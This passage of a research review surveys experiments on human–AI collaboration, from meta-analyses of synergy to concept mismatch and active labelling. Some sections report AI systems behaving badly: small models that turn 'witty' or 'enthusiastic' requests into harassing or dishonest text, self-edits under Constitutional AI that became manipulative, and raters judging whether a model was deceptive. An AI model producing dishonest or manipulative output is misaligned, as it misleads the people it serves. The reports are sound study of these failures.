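A meta-analysis takes so long to do by hand that its authors rarely update it, which is a problem when the technology changes every few months. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released AutoAnalysis, in which AI agents carry out the review and repeat it on a schedule. The researchers registered the criteria and main analyses before running it. The process has five steps:

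1. The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Whenever a paper qualifies, an agent looks up the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. By October 26 this had produced 15,495 records.
2. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers.
3. Another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full text of each paper, checked it against the criteria and kept 420.
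4. The same model extracted average scores, standard deviations and numbers of participants, which gave 1,955 effect sizes.
5. A statistical model combined them, allowing for the fact that results from the same experiment are related.

To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, be in English, and report an experiment in which people worked with generative AI. The experiment had to compare the combination with people working alone, but did not have to test the AI alone.

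The average g was 0.53 for human augmentation (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and −0.35 for synergy (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The synergy estimate rests on much less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Those 54 supplied 171 effect sizes, about 9% of the total, and may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. Without the eight that had unusually large or small effects, average synergy is −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

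Almost none of the papers were in the 2024 analysis, so this is a replication with newer AI systems. The loss looks larger than the earlier −0.23, but the two intervals overlap too much to conclude that synergy has become harder to achieve. Peer review takes time, so most of these experiments probably used weaker models than the best ones available in October 2026.

Both averages are poor guides to any particular use of AI. About 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The experiments differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems, and in whether they measured speed, accuracy or creative quality.

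To find the sources of this variation, Vaccaro and colleagues tested moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. Augmentation was again greater when the AI was better than the human alone, and also when the AI explained its output. It was smaller when the participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay.

Dividing the labor was associated with both greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and better synergy (p = 0.031). For the photographs, the AI might remove every picture without food in it and the person might judge the rest. The result fits the idea that each member should do what it does best, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested each moderator separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Correcting for even two tests in the standard way would raise the p-value for synergy above 0.05. Experiments that divide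 the labor may also differ in other ways, such as the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the moderator results as exploratory.

The pipeline could also make mistakes. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), which they call a "sanity check" rather than a formal test of reliability. They then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 recheck 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and the full-text disagreements were mostly over papers it couldn't access. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But with a sample of 30, up to about 10% of papers could still contain such errors, and the two AI models might miss the same ones.

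Publication bias is another concern for augmentation. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true average may be somewhat below 0.53. A similar test for synergy showed no significant pattern.

### Feedback and the chance to learn

People can't learn when to override the AI if they never find out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this is one reason for the negative average in the 2024 meta-analysis. They reviewed its 74 papers for how much opportunity each gave people to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never showed participants the correct answers. Only ten of the studies gave participants that feedback.

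Berger and colleagues then estimated average synergy with and without feedback. Each credible interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the data and the statistical model.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average g for synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
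| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Overall, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). When the AI also explained its answers, the improvement was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). The evidence was much stronger for studies with explanations, where the data were 21 times as likely under models in which feedback makes a difference as under models in which it doesn't. Overall, they were only 2.4 times as likely. Without explanations, there was no sign that feedback helped.

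This may be because an explanation gives people something to check, and feedback lets them find out whether it holds up. Suppose the AI calls a plate of tempura healthy "because it contains vegetables". After feedback shows that a few such plates are unhealthy, the person learns to distrust that reason. Without feedback, the same explanation may make the wrong answer more convincing.

The re-analysis doesn't establish that feedback causes synergy. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had other advantages. When Berger and colleagues added the moderators from the original meta-analysis one at a time, the direction of the result stayed the same. But the 24 effect sizes with both feedback and explanations come from only four studies, and their interval includes zero. The evidence that explanations without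 feedback are associated with losses is stronger than the evidence that adding feedback produces synergy.

Berger and colleagues also looked at three datasets that recorded each decision in order. Over time, people agreed more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. This is more direct evidence of learning, but following a better AI more closely only brings a person up to the AI's level.

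### An inventory game in which the team did best

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports synergy in a task where people could see the AI's reasoning and soon learned how each decision had turned out. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of a fashion product over a series of periods, losing sales if they ordered too little and paying to store the surplus if they ordered too much. The three games were based on real sales of swimwear, blazers and trousers.

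An ordering decision could involve a standard inventory algorithm, a large language model and the participant. The algorithm estimated demand from past sales, set a target stock level and recommended an order to reach it, counting stock already on the way. The language model received this recommendation, the product description and the date. It could recommend a different order, and it wrote out its reasons.

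Each participant played up to three games, each with a different arrangement. The researchers also ran the algorithm and the language model without a person. The score is the profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

| Contributors | Who made the final decision | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 0.376 |
| Algorithm and person | Person | 0.466 |
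| Algorithm and language model | Language model | 0.482 |
| Algorithm, language model and person | Person | 0.534 |
| Algorithm and language model, with written guidance from the person every four periods | Language model | 0.464 |

To test for synergy, Baek and colleagues compared the full team, in which the person decided, with "human-only" and "AI-only" conditions. The better of these two conditions in each game scored 0.484 on average. The team scored 0.534, about 10% higher (one-sided p = 0.0001).

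In the "human-only" condition, the person also had the algorithm's recommendation, as did the language model in the "AI-only" condition. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because people who manage inventory already use such algorithms. The experiment therefore shows that a person and a language model can improve on each other when both have the algorithm's help. It doesn't show how an unaided person would have done. They might have done worse without the algorithm's calculations, or better without a misleading recommendation.

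In the trousers game, a quarter of orders, on average, never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on the way and so recommended ordering too little. The language model sometimes detected this. When it followed the algorithm instead, participants often ordered more than it recommended. In the summer months of the blazer game, participants ordered less than the model recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. They also tended to depart from its recommendations just after demand jumped.

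The language model could make all these adjustments, so people weren't contributing a separate skill. Baek and colleagues conclude that the two reason in similar ways but don't always make the same mistakes. The two were also almost equally good, at 0.466 and 0.482, which makes synergy easier to achieve than when one is far ahead.

A team average can beat both baselines even if no pair of person and language model scores higher than the better of the two would alone. This could happen if weaker participants copied the model and stronger ones ignored it. To check for this, Baek and colleagues estimated how much people gained over the better of their own score and the model's. They had to infer this from the scores of different groups because nobody played the same game under two arrangements.

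The average gain was 0.048 in the swimwear game (0.004 to 0.091), −0.012 for blazers and 0.022 for trousers. The last two are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The mean of the three is about 0.02, less than half the headline gain of 0.05. Baek and colleagues also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants gained, depending on the game. But each game had only about 20 people per arrangement, and chance differences between such small groups can push this estimate above zero even if nobody gained, so the lower estimates in that range are weak evidence that anyone did.

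In the last row of the table, participants could only send the language model written guidance every four periods, and the score was slightly below what the model achieved without them. Some of their advice was sensible, such as to ignore the figure for stock on the way. The same kind of judgment was more useful when people could apply it themselves, although Baek and colleagues note that better models or more frequent guidance could narrow the gap.

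### Other experiments that tested the AI alone

Mixed groups of people and AI agents also did best in a word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). Players looked for a hidden word and received a score for how close each guess was to it in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. A different player usually took each round and saw the best guess so far. In the mixed groups, the researchers randomly assigned each round to a person or to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without telling the people that an AI might be playing.

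Groups that mixed people and Gemini agents scored 87.8 on average, compared with 65.3 for Gemini-only groups, and human groups scored in between. Gemini tended to keep guessing words close to the hint even when the hint was poor, while people were more willing to try unrelated words. Gemini made much better guesses in mixed groups than on its own, but people's scores hardly changed. Diversity among the players explains part of the gain, since combining Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the score to 72.8. The AI helped groups find good guesses sooner but didn't improve the guesses they ended up with, since the human groups had caught up with the mixed ones by the last two rounds.

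How an AI presents its answers can also matter a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They could beat the model only if the share of its wrong answers they corrected was more than 1.5 times the share of its right answers they spoiled.

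| Help from the AI | Repair rate | Spoil rate | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.7 | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 35.0% | 45.0% | 0.8 | 47.0% |
| Explanations by experts | 36.2% | 31.7% | 1.1 | 55.5% |
| Explanations by a language model | 47.5% | 10.8% | 4.4 | 72.5% |

People did better than the model only when they saw explanations from a language model. About two thirds of the improvement over seeing the predicted answer alone came from people changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the rest came from correcting more wrong answers. They still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

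*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that AI help had the opposite effect on repairs. Its 416 participants judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Choosing perfectly between the two would have given 78.0% accuracy, so a combination could have done much better than either alone.

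In one form of help, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short argument for each. Their accuracy was 61.7%, lower than that of Sonnet or the unaided raters. On the items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the other form, Gemini split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the raters. Their accuracy was 64.5%, about one point above Gemini alone, but on the items Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. One point is too little to be good evidence of synergy, especially as the researchers treat the differences between conditions as observational rather than as effects of the help.

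The overall figures also don't show that, in one set of tasks, raters with help did better on safe plans but worse on unsafe ones. Unaided raters judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly. With help, they judged 81.2% or 84.9% correctly, depending on the method.

Xu and colleagues tried similar methods on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with this help beat it by about one question on the 122-question test set. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

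Splitting questions into parts is a way of dividing the labor, but it had mixed results. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but made no difference on any of the three sets of deception tasks. The deception task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, but the model had split the conversations by topic, so people might answer smaller questions about gardening advice and none about suspicious behavior.

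## How an AI can follow an instruction and miss what the person means

An AI can do what an instruction says and still produce the wrong result, because it applies the words differently from the person who wrote them. Someone who asks for pictures of healthy food may get every picture with a vegetable in it. The right answer in such a task depends on what the person means, unlike in most of the experiments above, where it was the same whatever the person had in mind.

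### The argument that concepts come first

In their 2023 paper, Rane and colleagues argue that an AI can't reliably learn what people value without also learning which concepts they are using. The argument has three premises:

1. What people value in a situation, and what they are able to value, depends on the concepts they use to understand it.
2. People don't use every concept they have. Their attention is limited, so they plan with a simplified picture of the situation, called a construal.
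3. Nearly all methods for learning people's values from their behavior assume that people plan with a complete and accurate picture.

If these claims are true, an AI using such a method will sometimes mistake a gap in someone's knowledge for a preference. Suppose a pedestrian waits in a bike lane without realising it is one. An observer who assumes the pedestrian has noticed the lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

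The 2024 paper by Rane and colleagues illustrates the first premise with young children, who think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult may therefore find it hard to agree on a fair way to share juice.

However, the child and the adult could both want equal shares and disagree only about which shares are equal. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than "prerequisite" suggests, which is that people without shared concepts will have trouble acting together on a value they share. An AI could get around the problem by asking the person about every case, but that would save them little work.

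### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Rane and colleagues make the argument precise using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns which actions earn the most. The inverse method starts from someone's actions and infers which rewards they are pursuing. Write R for the rewards, T for how the world responds to each action, and ζ for the path the person took. The standard method uses Bayes' rule:

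P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T) × P(R)

For each possible R, the observer works out how likely the path would be if the person wanted R and planned with an accurate picture of the world, T. Rane and colleagues replace T with the person's own simplified picture, T̃, and infer it together with the rewards:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant.

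An example with invented numbers shows how the two methods differ. An observer watches Alice make three trips. On the first two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she gets fast food. On the third, she can reach the bakery from the street, and she goes there. Assume that when she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favorite 95% of the time, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes to that one. The observer starts with no opinion about which place she prefers or whether she knows about the unlocked buildings.

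| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.950 |

The standard method uses only the first two rows and gives a 95% probability that Alice prefers fast food. The joint method uses all four and gives a 91% probability that she prefers the bakery. This result depends on the third trip, because after only the first two the joint method would still give fast food a probability of about 65%. Allowing for gaps in Alice's understanding makes the observer less sure of the wrong answer, but the observer can find the right one only by also seeing her in a situation where those gaps don't matter.

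Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. The mazes contained blocks with lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. Some walkers used the notches, while others treated the whole block as an obstacle. The two methods did about equally well when the walker understood notches. In the hardest scenario, the walker didn't understand them and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method picked the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method picked the right one.

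They also give an upper limit on how much ignoring the person's picture can cost, measured as the difference in total reward between what an AI would achieve after learning by each method:

difference ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖₁

Here |R|max is the largest possible reward, and the last factor measures how far the person's picture is from reality where the two differ most. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the possible loss grows quickly as planning extends further ahead. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the loss is usually large.

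In a test of whether people reason like the joint method, 100 participants saw the same paths and judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. Between 98% and 99% identified the preferred goal in the three easier scenarios, and 70% did in the hardest. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's.

This evidence is limited because each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook notches and that a goal could then seem out of reach, so the experiment shows that most people can use this information, but not that they would think of it themselves.

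The joint method had a similar advantage, because the researchers built in the one feature that a walker might miss. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless such features. Missing a fact is also different from having a different concept. Alice and the observer could agree completely about what "unlocked" means. The equations allow T̃ to differ from T for any reason, but the experiments didn't test disagreements about what a word covers, such as whether "healthy" covers granola.

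### Do language models already share our concepts?

Rane and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that learning from human writing and using human words fluently doesn't prove that a language model shares our concepts. They borrow an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or many other things that fit what the linguist saw. A more practical example is an image classifier that learned to label pictures "wolf" when there was snow in the background.

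Quine's argument applies to people too, and they usually manage to understand each other. The argument shows that a hidden mismatch is possible, but measuring its size takes experiments.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated three psychology experiments with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In two of them, the models listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The highest correlation between the models' mix of responses to each word and the human mix was 0.37 in one experiment and 0.33 in the other, compared with 0.97 and 0.91 between groups of people. Larger models did not reliably match people more closely.

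In the third experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion, color and morality. The best correlation was 0.76, much closer to the human figure of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models could supply much of this information when a question named the dimension, but they didn't use it in the same way when it didn't. Most instructions don't name the dimensions that matter, so someone who asks for a picture that suggests "adventure" relies on the AI to fill them in.

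A model's list doesn't necessarily show how it applies a concept, though. A model might never mention awe when describing art and still sort artworks as people do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested more directly how seven models applied 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often made mistakes when using them to classify, write or edit something. So an AI that defines healthy food well may still sort the photographs badly.

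There is also evidence that models' understanding of words is getting closer to people's. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models organise word meanings more like humans do, although size explained only about 16% of the variation in similarity. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that all the models tested put probability words in the expected order and agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Models could still misunderstand the words in between, which people themselves interpret differently.

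### Finding mismatches with a thesaurus

Instructions often contain subjective words such as "witty" or "enthusiastic". Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, developed a way to find out where a model's use of these words departs from what people expect. It compares two thesauruses, one of words that have similar effects on the model's output and one of words that people expect to have similar effects. The method has five steps:

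1. The model responds to prompts that include the word, such as "write an enthusiastic article about cats".
2. For each response, a program calculates which change to the model's internal representation of the plain prompt, "write an article about cats", would make that response more likely. (This is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the representation.) The average over 100 prompts gives a direction that stands for the effect of "enthusiastic".
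3. The program compares the directions for different words. If two directions are almost the same, the words count as similar for the model. If the directions are different enough, the words count as dissimilar.
4. Three people look at each similar or dissimilar pair and say whether they would expect one word to bring about the other. For instance, should a request for an "enthusiastic" article make it more "dishonest"? Only unanimous answers count.
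5. The researchers look for clashes between the two thesauruses and test whether they show up in the model's writing.

An AI's response to an instruction can clash with what the person means in two ways. It can have an unexpected side effect, which is a change that people wouldn't want or expect, such as an insulting tone when the request was for something light-hearted. It can also be an inadequate update, which lacks a change that people would expect, such as more detail when the request was for a thorough answer.

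In the final test, GPT-4 compared each response with a response to the same prompt without the subjective word. The table shows some of the most striking results for two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Instruction | Side effect | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Edit a text to be "witty" | More "harassing" | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | Edit a text to be "witty" | More "incendiary" | 97% |
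| Mistral 7B | Write something "witty" | More disrespectful | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | Edit a text to be "enthusiastic" | More "unpleasant" | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | Write something "enthusiastic" | More "dishonest" | 97% |

These rates are relative. The 97% in the last row means that GPT-4 judged the enthusiastic version more dishonest than the plain one in 97% of cases, not that 97% of the enthusiastic texts contained lies. GPT-4 seems to have been a reasonable judge. Three people checked 200 comparisons and agreed unanimously on 75% of them, and GPT-4 gave the same answer in 97% of those.

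The researchers also tested pairs that people considered unexpected, without using the model's thesaurus to select them. When Llama 3 8B wrote texts, these side effects appeared 48% of the time on average, compared with 80% for the pairs that the full method found. A judge choosing at random between two texts would pick either one about half the time, so the 48% is weak evidence that side effects are common in general, while the 80% is much better evidence that the method finds real ones. The method was less successful with inadequate updates, where it averaged 28% in the same setting, up from 12% without the thesaurus.

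When a user asks for wit and gets insults as a side effect, the model may still share the user's concept of wit. It may classify an insulting joke as unkind but be unable to write a funny one that isn't insulting. Explaining what "witty" means could fix a mismatched concept but wouldn't give the model a skill it lacks.

Such side effects could also spread through training. In Constitutional AI, a model edits its own answers to follow written principles and then trains on the edited versions. When Mistral 7B edited answers to promote the "value of freedom", a phrase from the principles Anthropic published for Claude, the answers became more manipulative 85% of the time. Jones and colleagues warn that an AI judge might miss such problems or reinforce them, for example by rating a dishonest text highly for its enthusiasm.

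Both models are now old, and the rates may be very different for current ones. But other models have the problem too. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found that asking Llama 3 to be concise made it seem less expert, and asking Alibaba's Qwen3 to be polite made it less efficient.

### A poster for a five-year-old

An AI and a person can also interpret a request differently without either being wrong. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes a hypothetical client who wants a science-camp poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI adds bright colors and cartoons, but the client had in mind less text and bold, simple shapes, which also fit the request.

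They describe each interpretation as a "conceptual frame", made up of the considerations that guide someone's work on a particular task. The table shows a frame's main parts and how the client's frame might differ from the AI's.

| Part of the frame | Meaning | Possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The features that matter | The client cares about the amount of text, and the AI ignores it |
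| Values | The preferred setting of each feature | For imagery, the client wants bold shapes and the AI chooses cartoons |
| Relations | How features depend on each other | Only the client expects larger letters to have wider spacing |
| Constraints | What the poster must or must not do | Only the client requires the pictures to be scientifically accurate |
| Priorities | Which considerations matter most | The client puts readability before novelty, and the AI does the opposite |

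A frame also includes the direction for improving the poster and, more broadly, what kind of thing the poster is. Thinking of it as a museum display instead of a birthday invitation could change every row of the table at once.

The client sees only the finished poster and has to guess which part of the frame caused the problem. If they ask the AI to make it "less childish", it might remove the cartoons, tone down colors that the client liked and leave all the text in place. Asking for less text would be more useful, but the client would first have to realise that the AI hadn't considered cutting it.

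Subramonyam and colleagues call alignment "task-sufficient" when the remaining differences don't affect what the person and the AI need to decide or produce. A small disagreement about an accessibility requirement may matter more than a large one about what "playful" brings to mind. What is sufficient can also change during the work. A difference over lettering is harmless while the client is still choosing a general style, but it matters when the poster is about to be printed. Subramonyam and colleagues offer no measure or threshold for sufficiency.

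*Alignment Games* presents a framework but no experiment. The framework was developed from existing research and more than 200 hours of discussion, and the paper uses it to reinterpret problems that users had reported with three other systems. The paper acknowledges that the mismatches it infers may not have caused those problems, and that researchers still need to test whether the approach works better than ordinary prompting. It also doesn't assume that the frame an AI displays reflects the AI's internal processing. For example, an AI could list "amount of text" as a consideration and still fill the poster with words.

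### Whose concept should the AI match?

Concepts also differ from person to person. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the US to compare animals or politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most of their views were fairly stable.

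The researchers then grouped participants who gave similar answers. Their statistical model used a small number of groups and added more only when people's inconsistency couldn't explain the differences. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The probability that two random people had the same version ranged from 14% to 70% across the animal concepts and from 13% to 33% across the politician concepts.

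People were largely unaware of this variation. They tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. Someone who expects everyone to mean the same thing by "healthy food" has little reason to explain the phrase to an AI.

These results don't show that people would sort pictures of animals differently, since two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree on which birds are finches. But Marti and colleagues cite earlier research that found people disagree more about whether a word applies to unusual examples than to typical ones. For instance, people drew the line between cups and bowls in different places.

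The right answer can also depend on the purpose. In 1893, the US Supreme Court decided that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes because the law should follow the word's ordinary meaning, not its botanical one.

There may therefore be no single human concept of healthy food for an AI to match. An AI that matches the average view can come close to each person's view and still get something wrong for everyone. Suppose Ann thinks granola and cheese are healthy but juice isn't, Ben accepts juice and cheese but not granola, and Carla accepts juice and granola but not cheese. An AI that follows the average would call all three foods healthy. It would disagree with each person about one food, while any two of the people disagree with each other about two.

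*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) reports a similar pattern in word associations. Durstewitz compared the first three words that people and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for 25 sensitive concepts, such as "gender" and "addiction". For 22 of them, Gemini's responses were on average closer in meaning to people's responses than people's were to each other. Gemini's responses were also much less diverse. The distances between people's responses varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between Gemini's.

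This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large gap that Chlapanis and colleagues found. Durstewitz measured overall closeness in meaning, while Chlapanis and colleagues looked at whether responses were emotional, social, sensory or purely verbal. Durstewitz tested a single model and describes his result as a proof of concept.

Training models to please people in general may reduce this diversity further. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found that no model they tested was as conceptually diverse as people, and that models trained on human or AI feedback about their answers were generally less diverse than versions without that training. A typical view can be a good first guess, but the AI needs input from the person to learn how their view differs. A person's concept may also change as they work.

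### Facts and personal concepts

The role of human input depends on whether the AI is trying to get a fact right or match someone's own concept. Whether a dish contains peanuts is a fact, so the person and the AI can both be wrong about it, and the person helps only by correcting the AI's errors.

If the task is to fill a folder with photographs of food that one particular person considers healthy, that person's considered view determines the right answers. They would score 100% alone, apart from careless mistakes, so adding an AI almost by definition can't produce synergy in accuracy. The AI can still spare them from looking at several thousand photographs.

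The AI's score without help then measures how well it inferred the person's concept from the instruction, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 scores for "healthy food" did. If the AI sorts 85% of the photographs as the person would, and 93% after the person has answered a few questions, their input improved its accuracy by 8 percentage points. Whether that gain justifies the effort depends on how long the questions took to answer.

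One conversation can involve both kinds of target. The person may be mistaken when they say that the white cubes in a salad are tofu and not feta, but they get to decide that feta doesn't belong in their folder, even if a dietitian would disagree.

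## Teaching a concept by labelling examples

A person can teach an AI a concept by labelling examples, even if they would struggle to define it. Someone who can't say exactly what makes a dish healthy can usually look at a photograph and decide in a second or two whether the dish is healthy. But the AI has to use a few hundred of these labels to classify thousands or millions of other pictures, so it matters which pictures the person labels.

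### The labelling loop

Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *Agile Modeling*, introduced a labelling system for subjective visual concepts at Google. They tested it with 14 volunteers, each of whom taught it one concept. For "healthy dish", the process went as follows:

1. The person names the concept and adds search phrases. The positive phrases included "salad" and "fish dish", and the negative ones included "fried food" and "sugary food".
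2. The system finds the images that best match each phrase in a large unlabelled collection, and picks 100 of them at random. The negative phrases bring in near misses but don't decide any labels.
3. The person marks each image as a healthy dish or not. Labelling 100 images took just under three minutes on average.
4. The system trains a classifier on the labels. The classifier can be small because a large pretrained model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, has already converted each image into a list of numbers that represents its content.
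5. The classifier scores about ten million unlabelled images. The system picks 100 for the person to label and retrains the classifier on all the labels so far. This step happens five times.

The person labels 600 images in total, and the whole process took 24 minutes on average.

Stretcu and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC PR). This is roughly the classifier's average precision as the cut-off for flagging an image moves from strict to lenient. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of test images that belong to the concept, which was 0.36 for "healthy dish".

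The baseline was a "zero-shot" classifier, which used no labelled examples and ranked images by how well they matched the concept's name. The volunteers' classifiers beat it by at least 3% after five minutes and by 16% after 24 minutes. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds of step 5. With CLIP, the first 100 labels alone produced a classifier slightly worse than the baseline.

### Choosing the next image

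In step 5, the system uses uncertainty sampling, which picks the images the classifier is least sure about. For each image, it subtracts the probability of the second most likely answer from that of the most likely one:

margin = P(most likely answer) − P(second most likely answer)

The images with the smallest margins go to the person. The table shows three photographs with invented probabilities.

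| Photograph | P(healthy) | P(not healthy) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamed broccoli | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Salad with creamy dressing | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Glazed doughnut | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The system would select the salad for labelling, because that label could change the classifier's predictions for many similar dishes. Labels for the broccoli and the doughnut would probably only confirm what it already predicts.

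Uncertainty sampling can waste labels on images that more labels would not make easier to classify. If a photograph is too blurred to show what is on the plate, the person's answer is little better than a guess, and the method may keep selecting other blurred photographs. The 100 most uncertain images may also include dozens of nearly identical salads, when labelling one would have been enough.

Retraining more often reduces this repetition. For the same total number of labels, Stretcu and colleagues got better results with batches of 50 than with batches of 200. They chose batches of 100 because the person has to wait a minute or two each time the system retrains.

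Confident mistakes are likely to go uncorrected. If the classifier wrongly gives a plate of vegetable tempura a 98% chance of being healthy, the margin is 0.96 and the person will probably never see it. Yet correcting this mistake could help the classifier more than labelling another borderline salad.

The benefit of uncertainty sampling over random selection also depends on the task. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, compared the two methods on text. When a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, uncertainty sampling raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 91.6%. When it had to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive, accuracy rose only from 87.6% to 87.9%. The review model had already learned from e-book reviews, so well-chosen examples probably had less to add.

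### Labels from the concept's owner and from a crowd

A person could write instructions and pay others to label the images instead of labelling 600 themselves. Stretcu and colleagues tested this by giving crowd workers instructions from the concept's owner, including difficult cases the owner had noticed. Three workers labelled each image, and the majority decided its label. The table shows the AUC PR of the resulting classifiers. The hard concepts are the seven on which the zero-shot baseline did worst.

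| Concept | 600 owner labels | 600 crowd labels | 3,000 crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy dish | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gourmet tuna | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Stop sign | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Home fragrance | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Dance | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Average of 7 hard concepts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of 7 easy concepts | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

On the hard concepts, 600 labels from the owner trained a better classifier on average than 3,000 from the crowd. Extra crowd labels lowered average performance, perhaps because they taught the classifier a different concept from the owner's more thoroughly. A concept could be hard without being a matter of taste. The owner of "stop sign" counted only real signs in traffic and excluded drawings and posters, a simple rule that a crowd worker could easily forget.

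The owners also labelled the test images, so these scores measure agreement with the owner, not knowledge of nutrition. Each concept had only one owner, so some of the differences could also reflect how consistently that person labelled.

Stretcu and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the owner's 600 labels improved further, on average, after a round of 500 crowd labels.

### Replacing most of the labels with a language model

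Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Collaborator*, kept the loop but had AI models do most of the labelling. The person gives a concept name and, if they wish, a description. If they don't, a language model writes one that they can edit. The system then works as follows:

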